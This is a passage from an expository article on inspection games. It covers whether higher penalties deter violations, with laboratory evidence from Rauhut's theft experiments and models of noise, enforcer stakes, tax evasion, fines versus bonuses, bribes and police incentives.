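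The researchers designed the new game so that noise alone could not explain a preference for safety. Each player had a safe option that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.70 or $0.10. If players care only about average payoffs, the column player takes the risky option 53% of the time in the Nash equilibrium and, as Goeree and colleagues prove, at least 50% of the time in any quantal response equilibrium. In six ten-round sessions with 68 people in total, column players took the risky option only 35% of the time, and less than half the time in every session.

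The same people also made ten choices between a safe and a risky lottery, with no opponent involved. Those choices implied a risk aversion of about 0.3, a little lower than the estimate from the game. This is good evidence that the players really were risk averse. A better fit to the original data would be weaker evidence, because adding an adjustable number to a model nearly always improves its fit. A competing model, in which people misjudge probabilities, fitted Ochs's data about as well, but only if people gave too little weight to small probabilities, and earlier research had usually found the opposite.

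Risk aversion cannot produce the own-payoff effect by itself. Suppose that inspectors in the running example mind losing 5 twice as much as they enjoy gaining 5. An inspection is then worth making only if x × 5 exceeds (1 − x) × 10, and the equilibrium violation rate rises from 50% to 67%. But it is 67% whether the penalty is 6 or 25, because the penalty still does not enter the inspector's calculation. If the drivers are risk-averse, only the inspection rate changes. Goeree and colleagues write that neither risk aversion nor quantal response "alone can account for the data" across the games they studied.

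Their estimates also come from games in which people could only win. Goeree and colleagues warn against applying them to losses, where people may be indifferent to risk or even seek it. A fine is a loss, so the finding that people discount large prizes does not show how heavily they weigh large penalties.

Other researchers have proposed that players care about the opponent's payoff or dislike not knowing the opponent's odds. The Tsinghua experimenters found that a quantal response model fitted their row players best if it included some spite toward the opponent, whereas Goeree and Holt's results had pointed to altruism. The parameter for concern about the opponent's payoff is hard to use for prediction because its sign changed between two groups playing the same game.

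### Impulse balance equilibrium

Reinhard Selten proposed that players look back after each round at what the other option would have paid, rather than calculating averages. If it would have paid more, they feel an impulse toward it equal to the difference. Losses count double, because people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. A payoff counts as a loss if it is below the amount the player could have been certain of getting. In an impulse balance equilibrium, the impulses in both directions are equally strong on average.

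In the inspection game, drivers can be certain of 0 by obeying the limit and officers by staying at the station. There are four regrets:

| What happened | Who regrets it | Strength of the impulse |
|---|---|---|
| Driver obeys, no patrol | Driver, who missed a gain of 5 | 5 |
| Driver speeds, patrol present | Driver, who lost p − 5 | 2 × (p − 5) |
| Officer inspects, driver obeys | Officer, who lost 5 | 10 |
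| Officer stays in, driver speeds | Officer, who missed a gain of 5 | 5 |

Each impulse counts as often as its situation occurs. Balance for the driver and for the officer requires

(1 − x)(1 − y) × 5 = xy × 2(p − 5)

x(1 − y) × 5 = (1 − x)y × 10

Raising the penalty from 6 to 25 lowers the violation rate in the solution from 69% to 33% and the inspection rate from 53% to 20%. The own-payoff effect appears because the driver's regret depends on the penalty. A driver caught at the higher penalty feels an impulse of 40 toward obeying the limit, compared with 2 at the lower one.

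*Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) defined the concept for games without negative payoffs. Giving every player 20 points at the start would remove the negative payoffs here without changing either equation. The theory also assumes that players learn what the other side did, as they do in most laboratories. On the road, a driver who obeys the limit may never find out whether there was a patrol, and an officer at the station does not see who sped.

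### Which theory fits best

Selten and Chmura compared impulse balance with Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium and two theories in which players rely on small samples. In action-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls seven of the opponent's choices and picks the best response to them. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, a player tries each option six times and chooses the one with the higher total payoff. They set the action sample at seven in advance, but chose six for the payoff samples because it fitted the data best.

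The experiment covered 12 games and 108 separate groups of eight people. Each person played 200 rounds against randomly chosen opponents from their own group. Impulse balance predicted play best, followed by payoff-sampling, action-sampling, quantal response and Nash, although the difference between the top two was not statistically reliable.

Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment*, found errors in the calculations. After correcting them, they concluded that Nash was clearly the worst of the five concepts and that the other four performed about equally well. They also argued that impulse balance had succeeded in other experiments because it counted losses twice. In the safe-and-risky game it did much better than the other concepts, but when they built the same loss aversion into those, all except Nash did better than impulse balance.

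Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games: Reply*, admitted the errors but disputed the conclusions. In the corrected data, quantal response never did significantly better than impulse balance or the two sampling theories, and it did worse in several comparisons. Impulse balance did significantly better than the sampling theories in games where the players' payoffs do not add up to a constant, and significantly worse in games where they do. The inspection game is of the first kind, because the payoffs add up to 4 when a patrol catches a speeder and −5 when it stops a driver who obeys.

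On loss aversion, Selten and colleagues replied that the safe-and-risky game was a special case. In their own 12 games, adding loss aversion worsened the fit of the Nash equilibrium and the sampling theories. It improved the fit of quantal response in games without a constant sum but worsened it in constant-sum games. This is a reasonable defence, since 12 different games test a general claim better than one game designed to bring out risk aversion.

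Impulse balance has no adjustable numbers, because the factor of two for losses is fixed. Brunner and colleagues regard this as a handicap in applied work, while Selten and colleagues think a theory should make its prediction before the data are collected. Across the data sets in the comment, the best-fitting value of the precision λ ranged from 0 to 3.62, and the best-fitting sample size in action-sampling ranged from 1 to 12. This variation makes it hard to predict behaviour in a new game, where there are no data to fit.

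For the penalty result, the ranking matters less than the quarrel suggests, as the running example shows:

| Theory | Violation rate, p = 6 | Violation rate, p = 25 | Inspection rate, p = 6 | Inspection rate, p = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50% | 50% | 83% | 20% |
| Quantal response (λ = 0.2) | 59% | 28% | 54% | 39% |
| Action-sampling (7 choices) | 61% | 39% | 73% | 27% |
| Payoff-sampling (6 trials each) | 64% | 40% | 75% | 31% |
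| Impulse balance | 69% | 33% | 53% | 20% |

All four alternatives to Nash predict that violations fall by 22 to 36 percentage points when the penalty rises. They also all predict that inspections fall, so the strategic effect remains alongside the own-payoff effect. They differ more on how far inspections fall. If impulse balance counted losses once instead of twice, its predicted violation rates would stay at 69% and 33%, but its inspection rates would rise to the same two figures. The dispute over loss aversion therefore matters for how often inspectors check but not, in this example, for how much a higher penalty deters violations.

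## Laboratory tests of higher penalties in inspection games

The matching-pennies experiments changed a prize, not a penalty. A direct test of the penalty result must vary the penalty, let the inspector respond to it, and never give the penalty to the inspector, so that k and r stay the same. Heiko Rauhut, a sociologist, ran such an experiment at the University of Leipzig, and the running example uses its payoffs.

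### Theft under two penalties

The participants were students from various fields. They first earned money in a quiz, so that everyone had property of their own. The computer then made half of them violators and half inspectors for 30 periods. In each period, it formed new groups of two violators and two inspectors. Each violator could steal from the other violator in the group, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one of the violators, and earned 10 points if the check revealed a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other.

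Rauhut and Junker let people actually steal from each other because they wanted the game to resemble crime, which often harms victims more than it benefits criminals. This does not change the equilibrium, because violators lose 10 when the other violator steals from them, whether or not they steal themselves. The equilibrium violation rate is still 50% at both penalties, and the inspection rate should fall from 83% to 20% when the penalty rises.

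After each period, violators learned whether the other violator had robbed them and whether the inspector had checked them. Inspectors learned what their violator had done. Half of the sessions began with the low penalty and half with the high one, to avoid confusing the effect of practice with that of the penalty.

Two papers from 2009 describe such an experiment, but they almost certainly analyse the same data and count as one experiment here. Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* and the paper by Rauhut and Junker, which mentions the other as one of very few laboratory studies of crime and punishment, both report 196 participants. Rauhut and Junker ran nine sessions of 20 people and one of 16. Rauhut's slides from a presentation in Venice in December 2006 list the same payoffs, the same 30 periods and the same two orders, with 96 people in one order and 100 in the other. It is very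 unlikely that he reached this unusual total twice with the same design.

### Results

Rauhut and Junker calculated the violation and inspection rates in each period, which gives 15 of each for every combination of penalty and order. The observed figures below are the range of the middle half of each set of 15 rates.

| Penalty | When participants faced it | Violation rate, predicted | Violation rate, observed | Inspection rate, predicted | Inspection rate, observed |
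|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | First half | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 25 | Second half | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 25 | First half | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| 6 | Second half | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Theft and inspection rates were both lower under the higher penalty, whichever penalty came first. In a regression in Rauhut's slides that controls for the order and for drift over time, the difference was 21 percentage points for thefts and 15 for inspections. In equilibrium, the difference would be zero for thefts and 63 points for inspections.

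The inspectors therefore moved in the direction that Tsebelis predicts, but only about a quarter as far. In equilibrium, inspections fall just enough to keep the expected punishment for a theft at 5 points. In the laboratory, using the midpoints of the observed ranges, the expected punishment rose from a little over 3 points at the low penalty to more than 10 at the high one.

This makes the violators' response look sensible, but it was weaker than average earnings would justify. Someone who cared only about average earnings would always have stolen at the low penalty, where a theft gained about 1.7 points on average, and never at the high penalty, where it lost between 4 and 7. Theft fell, as Becker's model predicts, but with identical offenders the model would predict a far larger drop than 21 percentage points.

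In the sessions that began with the high penalty, the violation rate under that penalty was close to the predicted 50%. This is weak support for the equilibrium, because k/r is one half and people choosing at random would also have stolen 50% of the time. The inspectors in those periods checked about half of the time instead of the predicted 20%, which looks more like newcomers guessing than equilibrium play. An experiment with k = 2 and r = 10 would separate the two explanations, because the equilibrium violation rate would be 20%, while random choice would still produce 50%.

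The slides also show that the fitted violation rate rose by about 19 percentage points over 15 periods in the sessions that began with the low penalty, but stayed flat in the other sessions. The rise brought the violation rate closer to 50% under the high penalty but took it further above 50% under the low one. The regression assumes the same trend under both penalties, so it cannot show whether the gap in violation rates was closing. Rauhut concluded from a separate analysis that people learn only slowly in inspection situations.

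### Noise in learning and noise in deciding

Rauhut and Junker then simulated the experiment to find out what kind of mistake would produce these rates. Their simulated players do not know each other's payoffs. Each player estimates the rate of inspection or theft in the next period from how often it has met one so far. A violator steals when g − cp is above zero, where c is the estimated inspection rate, and an inspector inspects when sr − k is above zero, where s is the estimated violation rate. Game theorists call this way of learning fictitious play. Without mistakes, the simulated rates swing up and down, but their averages come close to the Nash equilibrium.

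The two models add random noise at different points:

- **Noise in learning** distorts the estimate. Violators replace c with (1 − ω)c + ωη, where η is a random number between 0 and 1 and ω is the share of noise. Inspectors distort s in the same way. Both then choose correctly, given the distorted estimate.
- **Noise in deciding** distorts the choice itself. A violator steals when (1 − ω)(g − cp) + ωη is above zero, where η is now between −1 and 1. An inspector follows the same rule with sr − k. Rauhut and Junker rescale the payoffs so that they also lie between −1 and 1.

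The two models differ at 100% noise. With noise in learning, a violator steals whenever g/p is larger than a random number, which happens 83% of the time at a penalty of 6 and 20% of the time at 25. These violators know nothing about inspections, but the penalty still affects them because they know their own payoffs. With noise in deciding, everyone chooses at random with equal odds, so the penalty has no effect.

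The table shows the long-run rates for the two rules with the experiment's payoffs, calculated from the formulas rather than taken from Rauhut and Junker's simulation averages. For noise in deciding, the calculation divides each player's payoffs by the most that player can win or lose on the choice.

| Model | Violation rate, p = 6 | Violation rate, p = 25 | Inspection rate, p = 6 | Inspection rate, p = 25 |
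|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise (Nash) | 50% | 50% | 83% | 20% |
| Learning, 25% noise | 63% | 38% | 90% | 14% |
| Learning, 50% noise | 83% | 20% | 83% | 20% |
| Learning, 100% noise | 83% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Deciding, 25% noise | 59% | 42% | 78% | 25% |
| Deciding, 50% noise | 63% | 38% | 63% | 38% |
| Deciding, 100% noise | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Observed, both orders | 54–72% | 33–52% | 48–64% | 31–56% |

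Noise in learning cannot reproduce the experimental results. A little noise gives plausible violation rates but makes inspectors respond to the penalty even more strongly than in the Nash equilibrium, while more noise makes violators respond too strongly. Noise in deciding comes much closer to the results, and Rauhut and Junker find that a noise level of about 50% fits best.

Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people's reasoning is limited. A common argument in criminology is the reverse, that punishment has a weak effect because criminals do not think rationally. In Rauhut and Junker's simulations, the penalty has no effect on violations when everyone reasons perfectly. They repeated the simulations for 25 other combinations of payoffs, and without noise the violation rate always depended only on the inspectors' payoffs.

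The fit is less impressive than it first appears. Rauhut and Junker compared the simulated rates with the observed ranges without a formal test, and they acknowledge that the results depend on the type of noise. The fit also depends on the rescaling. The calculation above divides the payoffs by 20 at a penalty of 25, where a violator can lose 20 points, but by 5 at a penalty of 6, so each point counts for a quarter as much under the high penalty. Without that change, the model with 50% noise would predict a violation rate of 29% at the high penalty, below the observed range, instead of 38%. Quantal response equilibrium has the same problem at the illustrative precision of 0.2, where it predicts 28%.

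The simulated averages also cover 1,000 periods, while people played only 15 under each penalty. Over so few periods, someone who is slowly learning the equilibrium can look much like someone who will always make random mistakes.

### Whose mistakes make the penalty work

Rauhut and Junker assume the same amount of noise for violators and inspectors. Allowing the amounts to differ shows that the claim about imperfect reasoning applies specifically to inspectors.

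If only violators made mistakes and inspectors always chose the better option, the violation rate would stay at 50% whatever the penalty. With the experiment's payoffs, the inspection rates would also equal the Nash rates, 83% under the lower penalty and 20% under the higher one.

Now suppose that only inspectors make mistakes, with 50% noise in their decisions. Violators who always choose the better option keep the inspection rate at g/p, so it falls from 83% to 20% as the penalty rises. Noisy inspectors check 83% of the time only if violations are very common, and 20% of the time only if they are rare, so the violation rate also falls from 83% to 20%. Perfectly rational violators would respond to the penalty much more strongly than the students did.

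In this model, a higher penalty deters violations because inspectors do not respond precisely to changes in the violation rate. Mistakes by violators only weaken this effect.

The inspectors may have chosen imprecisely because they had little money at stake. According to Rauhut's slides, a point was worth 10 cents to a violator but only 2 cents to an inspector. In the sessions that ended with the high penalty, about 40% of violators stole during the high-penalty half, so an inspection lost 1 point on average, or 2 cents. An inspector who checked in all 15 periods would have earned about 30 cents less than one who never checked, whereas a violator lost about 39 cents on average with a single theft. The inspectors' imprecision could explain part of the drop in thefts. Paying both sides at the same rate would test this.

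Inspectors may also respond weakly because they differ in how much they value an inspection. Even if they reason perfectly, such differences would let harsher penalties reduce violations, as in the earlier example where costs ranged from 2.5 to 5.5. Some students may have enjoyed catching thieves, while others may not have wanted to spend even 10 cents on it. Rauhut and Junker found large and lasting differences between people in both roles. They estimated that someone one standard deviation above the average had roughly three times the average person's odds of stealing, or of inspecting. Mistakes that are random in every period would not produce these lasting differences, but different tastes could. Different experiences could also produce them, because each player's estimate depends on whom they have met.

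Ishikawa and Fontanari propose a third explanation that does not involve reasoning about payoffs. In their model, people copy others who did better, and in a small population chance can eliminate an option. Once nobody commits crimes, there is no criminal left to copy, so crime cannot return. A high penalty makes this outcome more likely because it changes the cycle of crime and inspection.

The model's predictions do not fit the Leipzig data well. It predicts that crime is also likely to die out when the penalty is only slightly larger than the gain, and that the risk of widespread crime is highest at intermediate penalties. In the experiment, however, violation rates were highest when the penalty was 6 and the gain was 5. The students could also steal without having someone to copy, and neither stealing nor refraining from it disappeared. The experiment is not a strict test, because the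 model describes where a population ends up after a long time, not what happens in 15 periods. The model may be more relevant to habits that spread by imitation in small communities.

In the same model, the penalty stops mattering when there are far fewer inspectors than citizens. Crime then takes over if its initial share is below k/r and dies out if its initial share is above k/r. The experiment cannot test this prediction because it had equal numbers of violators and inspectors, although most real police forces are closer to the case with few inspectors.

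### Paying inspectors more

In equilibrium, a higher reward for inspectors should reduce violations and leave the inspection rate unchanged. In his 2006 slides, Rauhut recommended strong incentives for inspectors as the efficient policy, and he planned an experiment with a medium penalty and two very different rewards.

Rauhut published an experiment on inspectors' incentives in 2015. It had 200 participants, divided into citizens who could steal from one another and inspectors who could pay to detect thefts. Stronger incentives for inspectors reduced thefts, as the equilibrium predicts, but also increased inspections, which it does not predict.

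The drop in thefts doesn't help much in deciding which theory is right, because thefts would also fall if better-paid inspectors worked harder and thieves noticed. The inspection rate is more informative, because only the equilibrium predicts that it stays the same. Inspectors inspected more often, an own-payoff effect like the one violators showed in the earlier experiment.

Quantal response equilibrium predicts both changes. For example, suppose the penalty is 10 and the reward rises from 10 to 20, with the other payoffs as before and a precision of 0.2. The violation rate then falls from 50% to 42%, and the inspection rate rises from 50% to 66%. In the Nash equilibrium, the violation rate would fall to 25% and the inspection rate would stay at 50%.

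Violations fell in both experiments, but a higher penalty reduces them only because people depart from the equilibrium, while a higher reward for the inspector reduces them even if everyone follows it. Rauhut's recommendation to strengthen inspectors' incentives therefore relies less on people making mistakes than a recommendation to raise penalties does.

This conclusion assumes that both sides choose at the same time, as they did in Rauhut's experiment. In the theoretical model of *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, the inspector moves first, and better rewards for the police can then lead to more crime.

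### How far the results reach

Rauhut's participants were students at one German university, drawn at random from a list of 692 volunteers. The stakes were small, with average earnings of about 5 euros plus a 5-euro fee for taking part. The harshest penalty was 2.50 euros, and participants did not risk a job, a licence or a reputation.

Students may also have felt freer to steal in a laboratory than outside it. A constant dislike of stealing should not change the equilibrium violation rate, because it only lowers g. It could, however, change how strongly people respond to a penalty.

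The statistical results are probably less certain than they look. Rauhut and Junker accounted for the dependence among each person's 30 decisions, but not among the decisions of different people in the same session. About 20 people in each session kept meeting one another, so one person's thefts could affect everyone else's choices. The experiment had only ten independent sessions. The drop in violations is large and appears in both orders, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is less certain.

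The experiment also compared only two penalties, one barely above the gain and one five times as large, so it does not show what would happen if the penalty rose from 25 to 100. In the Nash equilibrium, the violation rate would remain at 50%, while quantal response equilibrium at a precision of 0.2 predicts a further drop from 28% to about 1%. A government that already has severe penalties would want to know which prediction is more accurate.

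Subjects also played only fifteen periods under each penalty. In the matching-pennies experiments, own-payoff effects were largest when people played once and shrank with repetition. Officers and habitual offenders have years to adjust, so the Leipzig results may overstate the long-run effect of a penalty on violations and understate how far inspections eventually fall.

Rauhut tried a longer version in a pilot study with 44 participants and 40 periods. In each period, a violator could steal from up to ten people and an inspector could check up to ten, which measures how often people want to take an option more precisely than a single yes-or-no choice does. Participants in both roles made money on average under the low penalty and lost money under the high one, whereas in the Nash equilibrium stealing and inspecting would both break even at either penalty. The main experiment showed the same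 pattern. The pilot always ran the low penalty first, so practice may explain some of the change.

As of 2026, no other laboratory appears to have repeated the comparison between penalties of 6 and 25. The penalty and reward experiments belong to one research programme, which Rauhut presents together with the simulations in *Crime and Punishment from a Game Theoretical Perspective*. The two experiments support each other, but they share a designer and a basic design, so any peculiarity of the set-up would affect both.

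Other experiments differ too much to count as replications. Spengler (2014), in *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption*, studied three versions of a three-player inspection game and tested one in the laboratory. The third player changes the strategic problem, so the results cannot confirm or contradict the Leipzig rates.

In an experiment reported in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015), some participants could take money from others, and a third party decided whether to punish them on the basis of uncertain evidence. The quality of the evidence affected how often third parties punished, but the size of the sanction did not. Potential violators responded strongly to how likely they thought punishment was, but not to how severe it would be.

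The violators' behavior contradicts the own-payoff effect, because a larger sanction lowers the payoff from taking money and should have reduced it. The enforcer's task differed somewhat between the two experiments. An inspector in Leipzig paid to find out the truth and could never punish an innocent person. A third party with only uncertain evidence might punish one, and a legal norm against doing so could matter more than the size of the sanction. In both experiments, enforcers cut back on punishment less than the inspection game predicts.

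*Encouraging compliance* (2014) compares fines with bonuses in an inspection game. The standard analysis of that game already predicts that fines deter violations, so fewer violations under a fine would not be evidence against the equilibrium prediction.

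## When the penalty changes the inspector's own incentives

In *Encouraging compliance*, fines reduce violations in equilibrium because the inspector keeps them. Tsebelis's police officer earns the same reward for catching a violator whether the fine is 6 or 25, so a higher fine changes only the driver's payoffs. Many real inspectors gain or lose from the penalty. A city may pay for its police partly out of traffic fines, and an officer may hesitate to report a driver who would lose a licence over it.

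### Adding a stake to the model

Let the inspector's reward for a catch be r + a·p, where a is the amount each point of the penalty adds to the reward. At a = 0.5 the inspector keeps half of the fine, and at a = 0 the game is the same as before. A negative a describes an inspector who dislikes imposing harsh penalties or has to do more work for them. Chiarini and Marzano (2016) remark in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent* that a harsher penalty calls for a more detailed and cautious prosecution.

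The expected payoff from inspecting, which was xr − k, becomes x(r + a·p) − k. The inspector is indifferent when this is 0, so

**x\* = k/(r + a·p)**

The violator's payoffs are unchanged, so the inspection rate is still g/p. The formula holds as long as r + a·p is greater than k.

In the running example, a higher fine can now lower the violation rate, raise it or leave it alone:

| Inspector's stake | Violation rate, p = 6 | Violation rate, p = 25 |
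|---|---|---|
| Keeps half the fine (a = 0.5) | 38% | 22% |
| No stake (a = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Dislikes harsh penalties (a = −0.1) | 53% | 67% |

The inspection rate is 83% at the lower fine and 20% at the higher fine in every row. If the officer keeps half of a fine of 25, a catch is worth 10 + 12.5 = 22.5 to the officer, who is then willing to patrol even if only 22% of drivers speed. If the officer instead has a distaste of 0.1 per point of the fine, a catch is worth only 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, and a patrol is worthwhile only if at least 67% of drivers speed.

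The effect of the fine depends on the size of the inspector's stake in it relative to the fixed reward r. If an officer keeps 5% of the fine, raising it from 6 to 25 lowers the violation rate only from 49% to 44%. If the fine is the inspector's whole reward, r is 0 and x\* is k/(a·p), so doubling the fine halves the violation rate. The Munich transport association comes close to this case because it keeps the fines its ticket inspectors collect. A higher fine there should reduce fare dodging even in equilibrium.

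A negative stake limits how large a useful penalty can be. At a = −0.1 and a fine of 50, a catch is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to the officer, which just offsets the inspection cost. Above 50, the officer never inspects and everyone speeds. If a were −0.2, this would happen above a fine of 25.

The own-payoff effect pushes violations down whenever the fine rises, whatever the inspector's stake. It therefore reinforces the equilibrium effect when a is positive and opposes it when a is negative. Quantal response equilibrium, at the illustrative precision of 0.2, gives a sense of the balance:

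| Inspector's stake | Nash, fine from 6 to 25 | Quantal response, fine from 6 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 38% to 22% | 57% to 20% |
| a = 0 | 50% to 50% | 59% to 28% |
| a = −0.1 | 53% to 67% | 59% to 30% |

With players this imprecise, violations fall by about half even when the officer dislikes harsh fines. They also fall at a precision of 1, from 64% to 48%, but at a precision of 10 they rise from 55% to 65%, much as in the Nash equilibrium. An inspector's reluctance therefore makes harsher penalties counterproductive only if both sides choose quite carefully or the reluctance is much stronger than in this example.

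### Tax evasion

Chiarini and Marzano use a tax-evasion game to argue that Tsebelis's result is misleading. A taxpayer owes T and either pays or evades. The revenue agency can audit at a cost c. If it catches an evader, it collects the tax plus a fine of d times the tax, for a total of T(1 + d).

Auditing an honest taxpayer brings in no extra revenue, so an audit is worth its cost only if the share of evaders times T(1 + d) is at least c. The equilibrium evasion rate is therefore c/(T(1 + d)). This is the formula above with r = 0 and a = 1, because the evader's whole loss goes to the agency. The taxpayer saves T by evading and loses T(1 + d) if audited, so the equilibrium audit rate is 1/(1 + d).

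If the tax is 100 and an audit costs 20, the rates are:

| Fine as a share of the tax | Evasion rate | Audit rate | Agency's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 67% | 86.7 |
| 100% | 10% | 50% | 90 |
| 200% | 7% | 33% | 93.3 |

The taxpayer ends up with income minus T on average, whatever the fine, while the agency does better as the fine rises. Chiarini and Marzano therefore call a higher fine a Pareto improvement, since it makes the agency better off without making the taxpayer worse off.

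They then go too far by claiming that the payoffs in any crime game must be linked in this way, even where nobody can value them in money. The link exists in their game because the agency collects the fine. A longer prison sentence for burglary brings the police no money and, if anything, costs the state money. Their criticism is sound for fines that the enforcer collects, but for other penalties the sign of a is an open question, and a negative sign would reverse their conclusion.

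Under Chiarini and Marzano's formulas, the agency audits only a third of taxpayers when the fine is 200%, so the most common outcome, in about 62% of cases, is an honest taxpayer and no audit. This conflicts with their statement that rational players will end up with an honest taxpayer and an audit if the penalty is very high.

They conclude that tougher penalties deter evasion on the condition, drawn from Italian history, that punishment is certain and the government can enforce it. In the model, collection affects both what evaders lose and what the agency receives. Suppose the law sets a fine of 200% but the agency collects only half of what caught evaders owe. A caught evader then loses 150 on average, the agency receives 150, and the evasion rate is 13%, the same as with a fine of 50% that everyone pays.

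### Fines and bonuses for workers

*Encouraging compliance* reports an experiment by Daniele Nosenzo, Theo Offerman, Martin Sefton and Ailko van der Veen in which employers inspect workers. A worker chooses high or low effort, and low effort, or shirking, is the violation. At the same time, the employer decides whether to pay for an inspection. In some versions, a worker caught shirking pays the employer a fine. In others, the employer pays a bonus to a worker who is inspected and found working.

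The predicted shirking rates are 40% in the baseline game, 20% with fines and 70% with bonuses. An inspection cost of 8, a wage of 20 that a caught shirker loses, and a fine or bonus of 20 produce all three:

- **Baseline.** Catching a shirker saves the employer the wage, so the employer is indifferent when 20x = 8, and x is 40%.
- **Fine.** A catch is now worth 20 + 20 = 40, so x is 8/40 = 20%.
- **Bonus.** An inspection that finds a worker working costs 8 + 20 = 28. The employer is indifferent when 20x − 8 − 20(1 − x) = 0, so x is 28/40 = 70%.

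The bonus makes inspections expensive exactly when workers behave well, so employers are willing to inspect only if many workers shirk.

The computer paired more than 100 volunteers at random over a number of rounds. According to the Nottingham School of Economics' *Bankers, beware*, a 2011 briefing on the research, fines cut shirking almost by half compared with the baseline, while bonuses made workers shirk slightly more often. Nosenzo's explanation in the briefing is that employers tended to inspect less when they knew they would have to pay a bonus, which cancelled any encouragement the bonus gave.

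The result for fines fits both the equilibrium prediction of a drop from 40% to 20% and the own-payoff effect, because a fine makes shirking less attractive to the worker.

Bonuses separate the own-payoff effect from the equilibrium effect because the two push shirking in opposite directions. A bonus makes working more attractive, which should reduce shirking, but in equilibrium shirking should rise by 30 percentage points. Shirking rose only slightly, which suggests that the two effects nearly cancelled out.

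If the employer inspects with probability y, a fine and a bonus of the same size both raise the worker's payoff from working, relative to shirking, by 20y points. A worker who cares only about money should therefore respond the same way to both at any given inspection rate. The gap in shirking between the two versions has to come from the employers, who gain from inspecting in one and lose from it in the other, or from workers who feel differently about a fine and a bonus.

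Quantal response equilibrium reproduces this pattern if players are fairly imprecise. If effort costs the worker 15 points and both sides choose with a precision of 0.2, the predicted shirking rate is 58% in the baseline, 22% with fines and 61% with bonuses. At a precision of 1, bonuses raise predicted shirking from 46% to 69%, much closer to the Nash prediction. The weak effect of bonuses is therefore evidence of considerable noise in people's choices, or of another motive with a similar effect, such as gratitude for the bonus.

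The joint earnings of employers and workers were almost 19% higher with fines than with bonuses. The Nottingham School of Economics also reports that employers were better off with fines than without them, while workers earned less.

### Bribes

Corruption can also give an inspector a stake in the penalty. In the running example with a fine of 25, a driver caught by an officer would pay up to 25 to avoid being reported. The officer would accept anything above 10, the reward for reporting. If they settle halfway, the bribe is 17.5.

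If the driver pays the officer a bribe of 17.5 instead of the fine of 25, a catch is worth 17.5 to the officer and the violation rate is 5/17.5 = 29%. The inspection rate rises from 20% to 29% because the driver loses less when caught. With a fine of 6, the driver would offer at most 6 and the officer would turn it down, so the violation rate stays at 50%. Raising the fine from 6 to 25 therefore lowers violations from 50% to 29%, because only the higher fine leads to a bribe the officer would accept.

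A crackdown on corruption undoes this. Suppose an officer who takes a bribe now expects to lose 15 in punishment. The officer would then want a bribe of at least 25, which is the most the driver would pay, so bribery is no longer profitable. A catch is again worth 10 to the officer, and the violation rate rises back to 50%.

This is a weak argument for tolerating bribes, because the model assumes that officers take money only from drivers who have broken the law. If officers can threaten innocent drivers as easily as guilty ones, drivers have no reason to obey the speed limit.

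### Inspectors who want something to catch

Giving inspectors a larger reward for catching violators lowers the violation rate when both sides choose at the same time, as in Rauhut's experiment. It raises the rate in the model from Luciano Andreozzi's 2004 paper *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, where the inspector moves first and the violators respond to the inspection rate.

The running example can show how this happens, with two changes. Drivers' gains from speeding are now spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the police lose 4 from every violation, whether or not they catch it. With a fine of 25, a driver speeds if the gain is more than 25 times the inspection rate, so the share of drivers who speed is 1 − 2.5y:

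| Inspection rate | Violation rate | Catches per 100 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10 |
| 25% | 38% | 9.4 |
| 30% | 25% | 7.5 |
| 40% | 0% | 0 |

Above an inspection rate of 20%, more inspections lead to fewer catches, because they deter more drivers than the extra patrols find. A police force that moves first takes this into account. With a reward of 10 for each catch, its best inspection rate is 30%. If the reward doubles to 20, catches matter more relative to the harm from speeding, so its best rate falls to 25% and violations rise from 25% to 38%.

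The same thing happens if the police receive half of the fine, which raises the value of a catch from 10 to 22.5. This reduces violations from 50% to 22% when both sides choose simultaneously, but increases them from 25% to 39% when the police move first. Whether inspectors should keep part of the fine therefore depends on whether they can set an inspection rate that violators then respond to.

The result also depends on the police disliking violations. If they cared only about rewards, they would inspect rarely so that there were many speeders to catch, and doubling the reward would lower violations from 75% to 63%. They would never inspect so often that more inspection would reduce catches.

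Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, build on a related argument by A. Mitchell Polinsky (1980). Enforcers funded by the penalties they collect expect strong deterrence to cut their revenue, so a government may be unable to get a lot of monitoring from them. In Buechel and Muehlheusser's example, detections first rise and then fall as monitoring increases, as in the table above.

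Adamson and Rentschler (2021), in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime*, reach a similar result in a model where a police officer divides time between patrolling and investigating, and civilians choose between producing and stealing. As the officer's incentives get stronger, crime first falls, but beyond some point it rises. The share of crimes that the police solve goes up at the same time, so a government that judged its police by that share would think the stronger incentives were working.

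An inspector may be able to act as the first mover without announcing an inspection rate. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studied a single inspector who plans ahead and faces a population of potential offenders who do not. This inspector does as well as one who could commit to an inspection rate. A police force that has patrolled the same roads for decades is arguably closer to this inspector than to Tsebelis's officer, who chooses at the same moment as the driver.

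### Whether violators care who gets the money

The formula k/(r + a·p) assumes that violators care how much they pay but not who receives it. *Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large* (Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this assumption with 447 participants in Paris.

Each group had an enforcer, a potential offender and a potential victim, who had each earned 500 points in a counting task. The enforcer first decided whether to spend 50 points on a 50% chance of detecting a theft. The offender saw this decision and then chose how much to take from the victim, up to 500 points, and kept half of it. A detected offender paid a fine of 250 points.

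An offender who took everything gained 250 and, if the enforcer had invested, lost 125 on average. Stealing was therefore profitable even under enforcement, so anyone who refrained had reasons other than money. The fine went to a food charity in one version of the game and to the enforcer in another. The amount and the chance of detection were the same in both.

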